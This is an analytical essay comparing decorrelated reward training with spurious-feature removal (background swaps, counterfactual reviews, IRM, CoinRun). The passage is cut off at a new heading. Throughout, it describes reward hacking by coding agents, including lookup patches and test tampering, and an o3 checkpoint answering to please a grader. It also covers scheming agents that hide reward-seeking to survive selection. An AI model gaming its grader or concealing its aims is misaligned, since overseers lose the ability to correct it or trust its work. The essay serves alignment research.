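# Why decorrelating reward from intended outcomes differs from removing spurious input features

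## Reward, intended outcome and the proposal to separate them in training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI companies use it heavily on language models, especially to teach them to write software. The score is an imperfect measure of what the designers want, because work can look good to the scorer and still fail at its purpose. A system trained on such scores might learn to do the work well or to look good to the scorer. For much of training, either one produces the same behaviour.

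One proposed remedy is to build training episodes in which looking good and doing the job require different actions, and to reward only doing the job. A similar method often works on image classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. It is disputed whether the two cases are similar enough for the method to work here.

### How reward changes an agent

The agent attempts a task, and each complete attempt is called an episode. A scoring procedure gives the episode a number, the reward. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the agent's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its response to any input, so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more likely and those in low-scoring episodes less likely. The adjusted agent attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats many times.

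The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that a model does not receive reward the way a dog receives a biscuit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts, and the training algorithm then uses the reward only to calculate how to change the model's parameters. Training therefore does not automatically make an agent want reward. It strengthens whatever internal machinery produced the high-scoring actions, and different machinery that would have produced the same actions would have earned the same score. An agent could still come to care about reward, but that is one of several possible results of training.

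### A coding agent and its grader

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program. An engineer might ask it to fix a bug in a function that counts the days between two dates. The function ignores 29 February, so some of its answers are a day short.

The intended outcome (O) is what the designers want to happen in an episode, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is a function that counts correctly for every pair of dates. The grader is the person, program or model that scores the agent's work. In this case it is a test suite, a program that runs the function on a list of dates and compares the results with stored answers. The suite's verdict (V) is a pass or a fail, and it may be mistaken. An audit (A) is a costlier and more accurate check that can overrule the verdict: a second engineer reads the patch, which is the agent's edit to the code.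 The reward (R) is the number that the training algorithm actually uses. It follows the engineer where there is an audit and the tests everywhere else:

R = A in audited episodes, and R = V in all others.

Even A is only a better measurement of O. The engineer can miss something too.

Companies train on arrangements much like this one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the one used by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models. The team's pipeline takes a real change from the code-hosting site GitHub, separates the repair from the accompanying tests, and rolls the program back to its broken state. The tests count as valid only if they fail on the broken program and pass on the repaired one. After that, the reward is whether a patch passes them. A wrong patch can still pass because the tests cover too little, and a correct patch can fail because the tests are wrong. The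 team found some test suites whose expected output was a typing error. The team thinks expert review would be more faithful to what people want, but nobody can supply it at the scale that training needs, so nearly all the scoring comes from V and very little from A.

### One behaviour, two possible aims

An outcome-seeker is an agent that chooses actions it believes will achieve the intended outcome, while a reward-seeker chooses actions it believes will earn reward. Suppose both are given the date bug, with a sound test suite that runs on dates they cannot see. Both repair the leap-year rule, the outcome-seeker because that fixes the function and the reward-seeker because that is the surest way to pass. Since the patches are identical, they earn the same reward, and nobody can tell from the patches alone which agent wrote which.

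In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore change a model's beliefs about the grader and test whether its behaviour changes to match. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an example in which the two aims conflict. A user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved late in a training run without safety training, for a random odd number. A stray block of text next to the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

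They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. A model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on what usually satisfies users. Their definition doesn't depend on why the model wants approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or use it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a narrower category, the "classic reward-seeker", which wants high reward on the current episode, and cautions that similar motivations may be just as plausible and carry different risks.

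A trained system's training target is whatever its behaviour is aimed at, which could be the outcome, the verdict or the reward. An agent that aims to pass the tests looks exactly like one that aims at reward until an audit overrules the tests, and then the two have reason to act differently.

To aim at reward, an agent needs some idea of what earns it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a trained system, and of how its designers train, grade and test it. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), compares a highly aware model to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the way essays are marked. She uses the phrase "playing the training game" for a model that uses this knowledge to make its behaviour look as desirable as possible, while knowingly disregarding its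 designers' intentions wherever they conflict with reward. A model can have the knowledge without the motive, since an outcome-seeker could know just as much about its grader and still fix the function because the function needs fixing.

### The proposal

Suppose the designers now plant a wrong answer in the test suite and let the agent read the suite. The planted answer gives 59 days from 1 January to 1 March 2024, but the correct count is 60. A real fix fails that test, while a patch that looks up the stored answers passes every test and leaves the function broken for all other dates. Since the designers planted the fault, they know that the test results will be misleading, so they send the episode to the engineer and reward only the real fix.

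This is a decorrelated episode, a training episode built so that satisfying the ordinary grader and achieving the intended outcome require different actions. The possibilities are as follows, with 1 for a high reward and 0 for a low one.

| Episode | Patch | Tests (V) | Bug fixed (O) | Engineer (A) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Real fix | Pass | Yes | No audit | 1 |
| Ordinary | Lookup of stored answers | Fail | No | No audit | 0 |
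| Decorrelated | Real fix | Fail | Yes | Approves | 1 |
| Decorrelated | Lookup of stored answers | Pass | No | Rejects | 0 |

In the ordinary episode, the agent cannot see the tests, so any answers it stores are guesses. A milder variant stores correct answers, but so few that both patches pass, and the engineer alone must distinguish between them.

The case for adding such episodes is good. Without them, nothing in the training data favours an agent that pursues working code over one that pursues passing tests. With them, the agent that goes by the tests loses reward each time it writes the lookup patch, and training makes that patch less likely. Only the real fix earns reward in both kinds of episode. The designers need only a supply of cases in which they already know that the ordinary grader is wrong, so no expert has to read everything. Such cases are not hard to make. For example,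 ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) discusses, deliberately uses tests that contradict written specifications.

Cotra described an early form of the idea, in which developers would construct artificial situations where lying appears advantageous and give the model negative reward if it lies. They would also look for bad behaviour that had earned reward by mistake and change that reward to a large negative number. She expected such measures to make a model behave well in day-to-day use, as far as its developers could tell, but doubted that they would stop it from playing the training game.

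The proposal is appealing largely because it resembles a standard fix in image classification. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. The hospital is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the right answer in training but does not determine it. The natural fix is to add X-rays for which the hospital predicts the wrong diagnosis, either by collecting them or by counterfactual data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing examples and labels each copy correctly. A classifier that relies on the hospital gets these examples wrong, so training pushes it to rely on the lungs instead.

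The same approach has worked on an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which reaching a coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomness reduced it further. The researchers compare this to supervised learning, where models also come to rely on unreliable features.

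The same reasoning can be applied to reward by treating "passes the tests" as the proxy, in place of "right-hand end of the level". Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse mathematically how models trained on preferences between answers come to rely on spurious correlations. The post that accompanies their paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, treats apparent success, meaning how successful an action looks to a grader, as one of these spurious features. Højmark and colleagues agree that the standard remedy for a model that has learned a proxy is to add cases in which the proxy and the true objective diverge, but they warn that this may fail against reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in the new cases too, so training has nothing to penalise.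 CoinRun differs in that its reward was correct in every level, and the agent learned the wrong goal only because of where the coin was placed.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

The lookup patch is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways. Coding agents do it often enough that researchers have built benchmarks for it. *SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking by the gap between a model's score on the visible tests and its score on a separate set of tests, because every model could pass the visible tests on every task.

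The Qwen Team's figures suggest how training can make a particular hack more common. Its agent solved 59.99% of its training tasks overall, as judged by the tests. The rate was 72.34% in the 4.32% of attempts in which the agent looked for an existing solution to copy, and 47.29% in attempts that involved tampering with the tests. These correlations are weak, but an algorithm that strengthens whatever accompanies success is more likely to strengthen the copying than the tampering.

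Højmark and colleagues stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model may have learned a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, and apply it without reasoning about how its work is scored. Older game-playing agents also hacked without such reasoning. One of them, trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave very well. If it believes that an engineer will read its patch, honest work is its best strategy. The researchers expect some overlap, since a model that carries out sophisticated hacks across many different tasks is more likely to be reasoning about reward in general.

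If decorrelated episodes make lookup patches disappear, the agent may have come to aim for working code, lost one bad habit, or learned that engineers read more patches than it had expected. The Qwen Team cut the rate of hacked solutions on three sets of bug-fixing tasks from 28.57% to 0.56% by filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring how the agent reached its answers. That result is valuable to anyone who wants working software, but even a fall that large is compatible with any of the three explanations.

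Those who doubt that the classifier repair carries over give three arguments. First, reward and outcome are rival targets for the agent's behaviour, whereas a hospital's mark on an X-ray is a feature of the input, so an episode that separates the tests from the outcome may not separate the reward from the outcome. Second, an agent with enough situational awareness can learn to recognise episodes in which its grader is fooled and an audit will decide the reward, and write the real fix in those episodes without caring whether the function works. Third, the agent's actions produce its own training data, so they can make reward and outcome correlate again, removing the contrast the designers built in.

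## How a spurious input feature is removed, and what makes the method work

A hospital's mark misleads an X-ray classifier because the mark predicts the diagnosis correctly in most training images. Engineers can remove this correlation by changing the images. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two animals and two backgrounds.

### Swapping the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that has to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert. The program learns to identify the animal by the landscape, so it fails on a cow standing on a beach.

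Suppose the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 950 of 1,000 training photographs. A rule based only on the background then scores 95%, while a rule based on the animal's shape scores, say, 93%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Training reduces errors, so it favours the background rule. Neural networks also tend to rely on simple cues, such as background texture, when several would work, as Delzer and Bender note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

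The designers now copy every photograph, replace the background with the other one, and keep the label. The background matches the animal in only 50 of the copies, so the background rule gets 950 + 50 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 50%. The shape rule still scores 93%, because the animals are the same. Using the background along with the shape no longer helps either, because every animal now appears once on grass and once on sand under the same label.

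In theory, far fewer copies would be enough, since the background rule already falls just below 93% with only 23 randomly chosen copies. But Delzer and Bender warn that a handful of exceptions may fail to prevent the shortcut, because a network can use the background for most pictures and memorise the exceptions.

### Film reviews rewritten by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) ran an early test of counterfactual data augmentation on real text in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Their classifiers judged whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers paid online workers to reverse the opinion in each of 2,500 reviews from the film website IMDb. The revised review had to fit the opposite label, remain coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest"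 and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

The workers change the label and the text that determines it but leave the misleading features alone, whereas the designers of the background swap change the misleading feature and keep the label. Both methods break the correlation between the misleading features and the label. In the original reviews, "horror" went with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so each now appears in both a review and its opposite and no longer predicts the label.

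The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two of the classifiers classified correctly. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple method that assigns a weight to each word. BERT is a language model that had already been trained on a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
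| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

An SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 87.3% and lowered its accuracy on original reviews by less than two points. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helped (last row), so the gain did not come just from having more data.

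A classifier trained on the same editors' revisions has an advantage when tested on revised reviews, so text that nobody had edited provides better evidence. The researchers tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, classifiers trained on the mixed set did better than those trained on an equally large set of original reviews. For BERT, the gain was 3.6 to 5.1 points.

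The proportion of edited examples also mattered. When the researchers added the 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 original ones, the SVM's score on revised reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%. The score of naive Bayes, another simple method, rose only from 42.8% to 48.4%, still below chance.

Hand editing is slow, at about five minutes a review. Howard, Singer and colleagues generated the revisions automatically in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) and allowed larger changes. In some settings, their revisions worked better than handmade ones. Later variants, such as tie training and reward model debiasing, apply the method to systems that learn from people's preferences.

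### Invariant risk minimization

To edit a photograph or a review in this way, the designers must know what to change and what to leave alone. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 in an attempt to do without that knowledge. IRM uses the fact that training data often come from several environments, meaning different sources or conditions, and that a misleading correlation is usually stronger in some than in others. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another.

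The method divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Lₑ is the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e.

Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary training. The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best available in each environment separately, which rules out features whose relation to the answer changes between environments.

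Since this problem is very hard to solve directly, the researchers replaced the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Lₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

In this version, Φ produces the answer itself, as a score for one label over the other, and w is a single number that scales all the scores. If a small change in w would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

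The researchers tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Next they coloured each picture red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test.

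The penalty can detect the colour because the right degree of confidence in it differs between environments. The best odds for a prediction based on colour are 4 to 1 in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single degree of confidence is right for both. The best odds for a prediction based on shape are 3 to 1 in both environments.

A model trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, where the colours had reversed. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given only grey pictures, so that it could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test.

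Other researchers soon found that the result was fragile. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided a coloured-digits dataset into environments in two other ways and found that IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, making colour the reliable one, and found that the penalty failed most clearly in that setting.

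Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, explained part of the trouble with a mathematical model in which the label has the same relationship to some features in every environment, while its relationship to others varies. For linear models, IRM reliably finds the stable features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, the varying features can combine into something that looks stable. For example, grass might be a strong clue to cows in one country and a weak one in another, and cloudy skies the reverse. A suitable mixture of grass and cloud would then be equally informative in both countries. Real photographs vary in far more ways than there are environments available for training.

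These papers are no longer recent, but later work has not resolved the question in IRM's favour. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that the usual penalty does not reliably produce the intended invariance. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as popular despite transferring poorly to new settings, both in theory and in experiments.

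Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They created a shortcut in three ways in each of three sets of texts. When they reversed the shortcut in the test, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had built the environments so that the shortcut varied between them and trained only one layer on top of a fixed language model. In the earlier studies they reviewed, IRM did little when the environments were natural genres of text, and better when researchers had made them differ in a known bias. So in practice IRM, too, seems to need someone who knows roughly what the misleading feature is.

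The simpler idea of adding altered examples has held up well. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, not including IRM, on images with little data and very strong misleading correlations. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactual pictures to the training set, performed most consistently. Its main rivals often needed labels showing which pictures contained the misleading feature, and such labels are rarely available. So few pictures broke the pattern that the researchers could not reliably tell which settings worked best for any of the methods.

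### Moving the coin

Decorrelation can also work in reinforcement learning. The CoinRun agents became much less likely to run past the coin when a few training levels had randomly placed coins. To confirm what an agent trained without such levels had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The part of the program that estimated future reward gave almost the same estimate whether or not a coin was in view.

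Altering a small share of levels is not always enough to remove a spurious feature. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in progressively larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still worked well when the cheese was always near it.

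In both games, the unintended goal was a location. The researchers could see it and move the coin or the cheese away from it, and the game rewarded reaching the object wherever it was.

### Four conditions for success

The method works in these examples because they meet four conditions, at least approximately:

1. Something other than the misleading feature settles the right label.
2. The designers can change the feature while holding fixed what matters.
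3. The examples do not depend on what the learner does.
4. The learner cannot profit by telling edited examples from natural ones.

The swapped photographs help only if their labels match the animal. Suppose the designers send them to hurried labellers who judge by the background. They would then label a cow on sand as a camel. The extra data would make the problem worse, because the background rule would get all 1,000 copies right and score 97.5% overall, while the shape rule would drop to about 52%.

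Arjovsky and colleagues built this condition into their theory, which lets environments change almost anything except the average relationship between the label and its causes. In their digits test, they assigned each label before choosing the colour. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%, including those in which the opinion had not changed. The condition is harder to apply to a feature that has some bearing on the answer. Grunenwald and colleagues found that they had to adjust the IRM penalty carefully for actors' names, which carry meaning of their own.

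An edit can change too much or too little even when the label is correct. If the software that cuts out a camel also removes its hump, the classifier learns from the copy that humps do not matter. In text, a worker who makes a negative review positive might also turn the horror film into a romance. Genre would then still predict the opinion, which is why Kaushik and colleagues prohibited unnecessary changes. Even so, two workers revising the same review often changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by less for long reviews, so the rule left much to each worker's judgment.

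Some spurious features are almost impossible to separate from the relevant ones. Delzer and Bender mention cancer detectors that learned to recognise a laboratory's staining pattern instead of signs of disease. Removing the background from a photo of a cow leaves the cow intact, but the stain runs through the tissue that the classifier needs to examine.

An ordinary training set keeps a photograph of a cow on a beach whatever answer the classifier gives. Suppose instead that a photo service starts with the 2,000 balanced pictures and adds only those that its current classifier labels confidently and its users confirm. If the classifier still relies partly on the background, it will be confident mainly about cows on grass and camels on sand. After the service adds 18,000 such pictures, the background rule is right on 19,000 of 20,000, so it is back at 95% even though all the swapped photographs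 are still in the set.

Training data can depend on the learner without causing harm. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation relies on this dependence. It looks for small changes to a picture that would reverse the current model's decision, and uses the altered pictures as new training examples. The designers' procedure decides which contrasts to add, whereas in the photo service the classifier's own confidence filters them out. Reinforcement learning always involves some dependence because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, updating the agent shifts the distribution of its training data. The CoinRun agent's moves determined which parts of a level it saw, but not where the game put the coin.

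Finally, a classifier may learn a separate rule for edited examples. Suppose the swapped photographs have a faint outline where the software pasted in the animal. A classifier could predict the animal that usually appears with the background when there is no outline, and the other animal when there is one. It would be right on 950 originals and 950 copies, or 95% of the whole set, compared with 93% for the shape rule. Because it ignores the animal itself, it would still fail on a real photograph of a cow on a beach.

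How well this trick works depends on how easy the edits are to spot. If the classifier correctly tells originals from copies with probability q, the trick scores 5% + 90% × q, so it beats the shape rule only when q is above about 98%. Kaushik and colleagues considered the same danger and trained models to tell original reviews from revised ones. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, the trick would score only about 75% in the photograph example. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text are also reassuring, because a classifier that used its better rule only on edited reviews would not be expected to improve there.

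IRM has a similar weakness. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on data far enough away. Its penalty is tiny, so it scores well in training. If the misleading correlation reverses in the distant data, the predictor gets almost everything there wrong. They proved that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

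## Why reward and outcome are rival training targets, not rival input features

The swapped photographs correct a classifier because each label depends on the animal, whatever the background. Reinforcement learning has no such independent label. When designers correct a misleading verdict, the corrected verdict becomes the reward.

### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A training example counts against a rule only if the rule scores worse on it than the intended behaviour does.
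2. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward (R).
3. In a decorrelated episode, the designers overrule the ordinary verdict (V) with an audit (A), so the reward equals A.
4. If the audit is right, the action that achieves the intended outcome (O) also earns the reward.
5. The episode therefore counts against an agent that pursues V, but not against one that pursues R.

Let a_O be the action an outcome-seeker takes, and a_X the action of an agent that aims at something else, X. An episode favours the outcome-seeker only if R(a_X) < R(a_O). The designers can build as many such episodes as they like if X is the tests' verdict, but none if X is the reward itself. In that case, an agent that knows what earns reward picks the action with the highest R, so the outcome-seeker's action cannot score higher.

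Designers can still separate R from O by making a wrong correction, but this rewards an action that fails at the task and trains the agent away from the intended outcome. In any episode where R and O require different actions, training favours the agent that pursues R.

In this comparison, the background of a photograph corresponds to V, and the label stored in the training file corresponds to R. Training cannot penalise a classifier for giving the stored label, whatever the picture. Engineers seldom worry about that, because a classifier that receives only pixels has little information except the animal and its surroundings. A language model, however, may have learned a good deal about how companies score their models.

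Ajeya Cotra draws a similar contrast in the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay. She describes an agent that learned to collect yellow gems in a maze and later went for yellow objects instead of gems. Varying the colour would probably have helped, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Some researchers hope that varying the evaluators would help in the same way, because their biases would cancel out and honesty would be the only strategy that pleased them all. Cotra agrees that uncertainty about who is grading might make a model less manipulative. But a model that understands its situation would still know that people were training and scoring it. More varied evaluators would change which strategy earned the most reward, but they wouldn't give the model a reason to stop looking for it.

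Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a related conclusion about an idealised agent that infers its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. Training a language model instead adjusts its parameters directly, so the result does not carry over without further argument. In both cases, though, the training signal carries information about O only through R.

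### Four kinds of episode

Suppose four equally skilled agents are patching the date-counting function, and all of them know which check will decide their reward. One aims to pass the tests, one to get the engineer's approval, one to get the reward, and one to make the function work. If two patches would serve an agent's aim equally well, it writes the one that takes less work. A "false fix" is a patch that leaves the function wrong for some dates.

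Each cell gives the patch that the agent writes and the reward it earns.

| Episode | V-seeker | A-seeker | R-seeker | O-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and engineer both right | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 |
| Tests pass a false fix, engineer rejects it | False fix, 0 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 |
| Tests fail the real fix, engineer approves it | False fix, 0 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 | Real fix, 1 |
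| Tests and engineer both wrong | False fix, 1 | False fix, 1 | False fix, 1 | Real fix, 0 |

The first row shows the ordinary episode with hidden tests. In the second, the agents can read a few correct stored answers, and the V-seeker looks them up because that takes less work than writing a real fix. The third row shows the episode with the planted wrong answer.

The last row needs a mistake that the tests and the engineer share. Suppose the engineer and the person who wrote the tests both thought that every fourth year was a leap year. The stored answer for the time from 28 February to 1 March 1900 is then two days, but the correct answer is one, because 1900 was not a leap year. A patch that applies the four-year rule passes the tests, and the engineer approves it. A patch that applies the correct rule fails the tests, and she sends it back.

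Over the four episodes, the R-seeker earns 4 and the O-seeker earns 3. Different episodes would change the totals, but the O-seeker could not come out ahead if the R-seeker's beliefs are accurate. Training also does some damage in the last row because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the training update pushes directly against the intended action where the grader's judgment departs from the developer's intent.

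Errors that nobody audits, such as the typing errors in the Qwen Team's test suites, have the same effect. The tests then decide the reward, so an agent that reproduces an error earns 1 and an agent that writes correct code earns 0. The A-seeker earns 0 along with the O-seeker, because it writes what the engineer would have approved had she looked.

A less obvious problem arises if both checks would accept either patch. The O-seeker writes the real fix and the R-seeker writes whichever patch is easier, but both get a reward of 1. Training therefore doesn't favor either agent, even though only the O-seeker has done the job.

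Even with a better audit, the R-seeker would still pursue reward. If a senior engineer who knows the calendar reviewed the first engineer's decisions, the false fix for 1900 would fail, but the reward would then depend on the senior engineer's judgment, and so would the R-seeker's behavior. Cotra's *Appendices* include a caricature of this process. A model called Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders grade its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders grade it, and so on. This is meant to teach Alex always to be honest, because someone better informed may be judging. Cotra expects it to prevent some kinds of deception. But Alex could work out that there is a limit to how well informed its judges can be, and act as though the best available ones were always grading it. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, with the brightest scholars of the age as final judges,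 complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward.

How much this matters depends on how good the final judges are. Cotra thinks that requiring answers to be justified would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive. She is much less hopeful about economics or policy, where even careful studies leave room for interpretation. A function that counts days is closer to the mathematics and physics cases. The designers could check its answers against a reliable calendar for every date anyone is likely to use, so an R-seeker would have to write a function that is very close to correct.

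Designers can separate O from R safely if they keep the better check out of training. Suppose the senior engineer reviews a sample of patches and her decisions affect no rewards. She may find that the agent writes false fixes wherever the first engineer misses them. Redwood Research recommends holding back some high-quality oversight in this way for evidence about reward hacking. Once the designers also train on her decisions, those decisions become part of R, and the designers need another independent check to find the remaining errors.

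Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes the designers' instructions but not the reward. For instance, they could tell the agent during training that in this exercise they want only a patch that passes the tests. A lookup patch then follows their instructions, so rewarding it does not teach the agent to disregard them. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy that reduces the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour but can still generalise badly.

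### When a reward-seeker is mistaken

So far we have assumed that the reward-seeker knows which check will decide its reward. If it wrongly believes that the tests always decide, it acts like the V-seeker and gets no reward in the second and third rows. Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seekers can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and that the written reasoning of current models suggests such mistakes happen. They add that any kind of model can misapply its aim, and that further training usually reduces these errors.

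A simple calculation shows how this affects training. Suppose an agent chooses its patch as a reward-seeker with probability p, and as an outcome-seeker the rest of the time. If the two ways of choosing earn r_R and r_O on average, the agent's expected reward is

J = p · r_R + (1 − p) · r_O.

Let one adjustable number, z, set the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that raising z makes reward-seeking more common. Training changes z in proportion to the slope

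dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_R − r_O).

The direction depends only on the sign of the last bracket. Let m be the share of episodes in which only the false fix earns reward, and e the share in which the reward-seeker misjudges the deciding check and loses a reward that the outcome-seeker earns. If everything else is equal, r_R − r_O = m − e.

Suppose the tests and the engineer are both wrong in 2% of episodes, and the reward-seeker misjudges the deciding check in 5%. The difference is −3 percentage points, so training makes reward-seeking rarer. If the reward-seeker's error rate then falls to 1%, the difference becomes +1 point and training makes reward-seeking more common. If the checks are always right and the reward-seeker makes no errors, the difference is zero, and this kind of pressure doesn't change the mixture.

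Decorrelated episodes can therefore work against reward-seeking while they still surprise the agent. Training changes the agent's beliefs and its aims together, and the result depends on which changes faster. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that training only updates a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings and leaves its underlying preferences alone. If a reward-seeker learned from a few losses that engineers read suspicious patches, it would stop writing lookups in those episodes and so would no longer lose reward there.

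### The behavioral selection model

Agents other than the outcome-seeker and the reward-seeker could have produced the same patches. Mallen, who wrote Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, covers this wider range with his behavioral selection model. He asks which motivations lead to actions in training that help those motivations influence the agent's behaviour after training. A motivation that does this well is "fit", in a sense borrowed from biology.

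Mallen answers with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the coding agent, the main path looks like this:

patch → verdict of the deciding check → reward → change in parameters → influence on the deployed agent → results of that influence

A working function increases reward only if it improves the grader's verdict, and a false fix can sometimes get the same verdict.

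Mallen describes three main families of motivation that do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want influence on the deployed agent, or one of its near causes, such as reward. Schemers seek that influence as a means to something else, such as a long-term goal of their own. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that together produce high-scoring behaviour. For example, a coding agent might copy stored answers when only the tests count and write careful code when an engineer will read it, with no single aim behind both habits.

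A competent member of any of these families would write the same patches as the R-seeker in the table and earn the same reward, so the designers could not tell from the reward which one they had trained. These agents could behave very differently later. Mallen suspects that agents with narrow aims, such as hardcoding answers to faulty tests, are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and less coherent outside their usual circumstances.

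Even "reward" covers several possible targets. An agent might care about the test results, the score in the log or the number that the training algorithm uses. These agree until, for example, a bug lets the agent overwrite the number while the tests are still failing. An agent might also care about the whole episode or only about its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, which makes each action more or less likely according to what followed it, an action at time t is strengthened in proportion to its return:

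G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), every action in such an episode has the same return, equal to the reward for the episode. So an agent that cares only about the return on its current action will behave the same as one that cares about the whole episode.

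The outcome-seeker belongs to none of the three families if the checks are sometimes wrong. If the checks were perfect, it would be only as fit as the others. Mallen does not think fitness-seekers are certain to arise, and he mentions inoculation prompting as one way to bring well-intentioned agents close to the maximum.

He also warns developers against simply training away the reward-seeking they notice. Suppose, as a test, they sincerely offer agents control of their own reward and penalise those that accept. An agent that wants above all to keep its influence would decline, giving up some reward now to survive the selection. The developers would then have removed the visible reward-seekers and kept an agent whose aims are harder to detect.

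### Turner's objection

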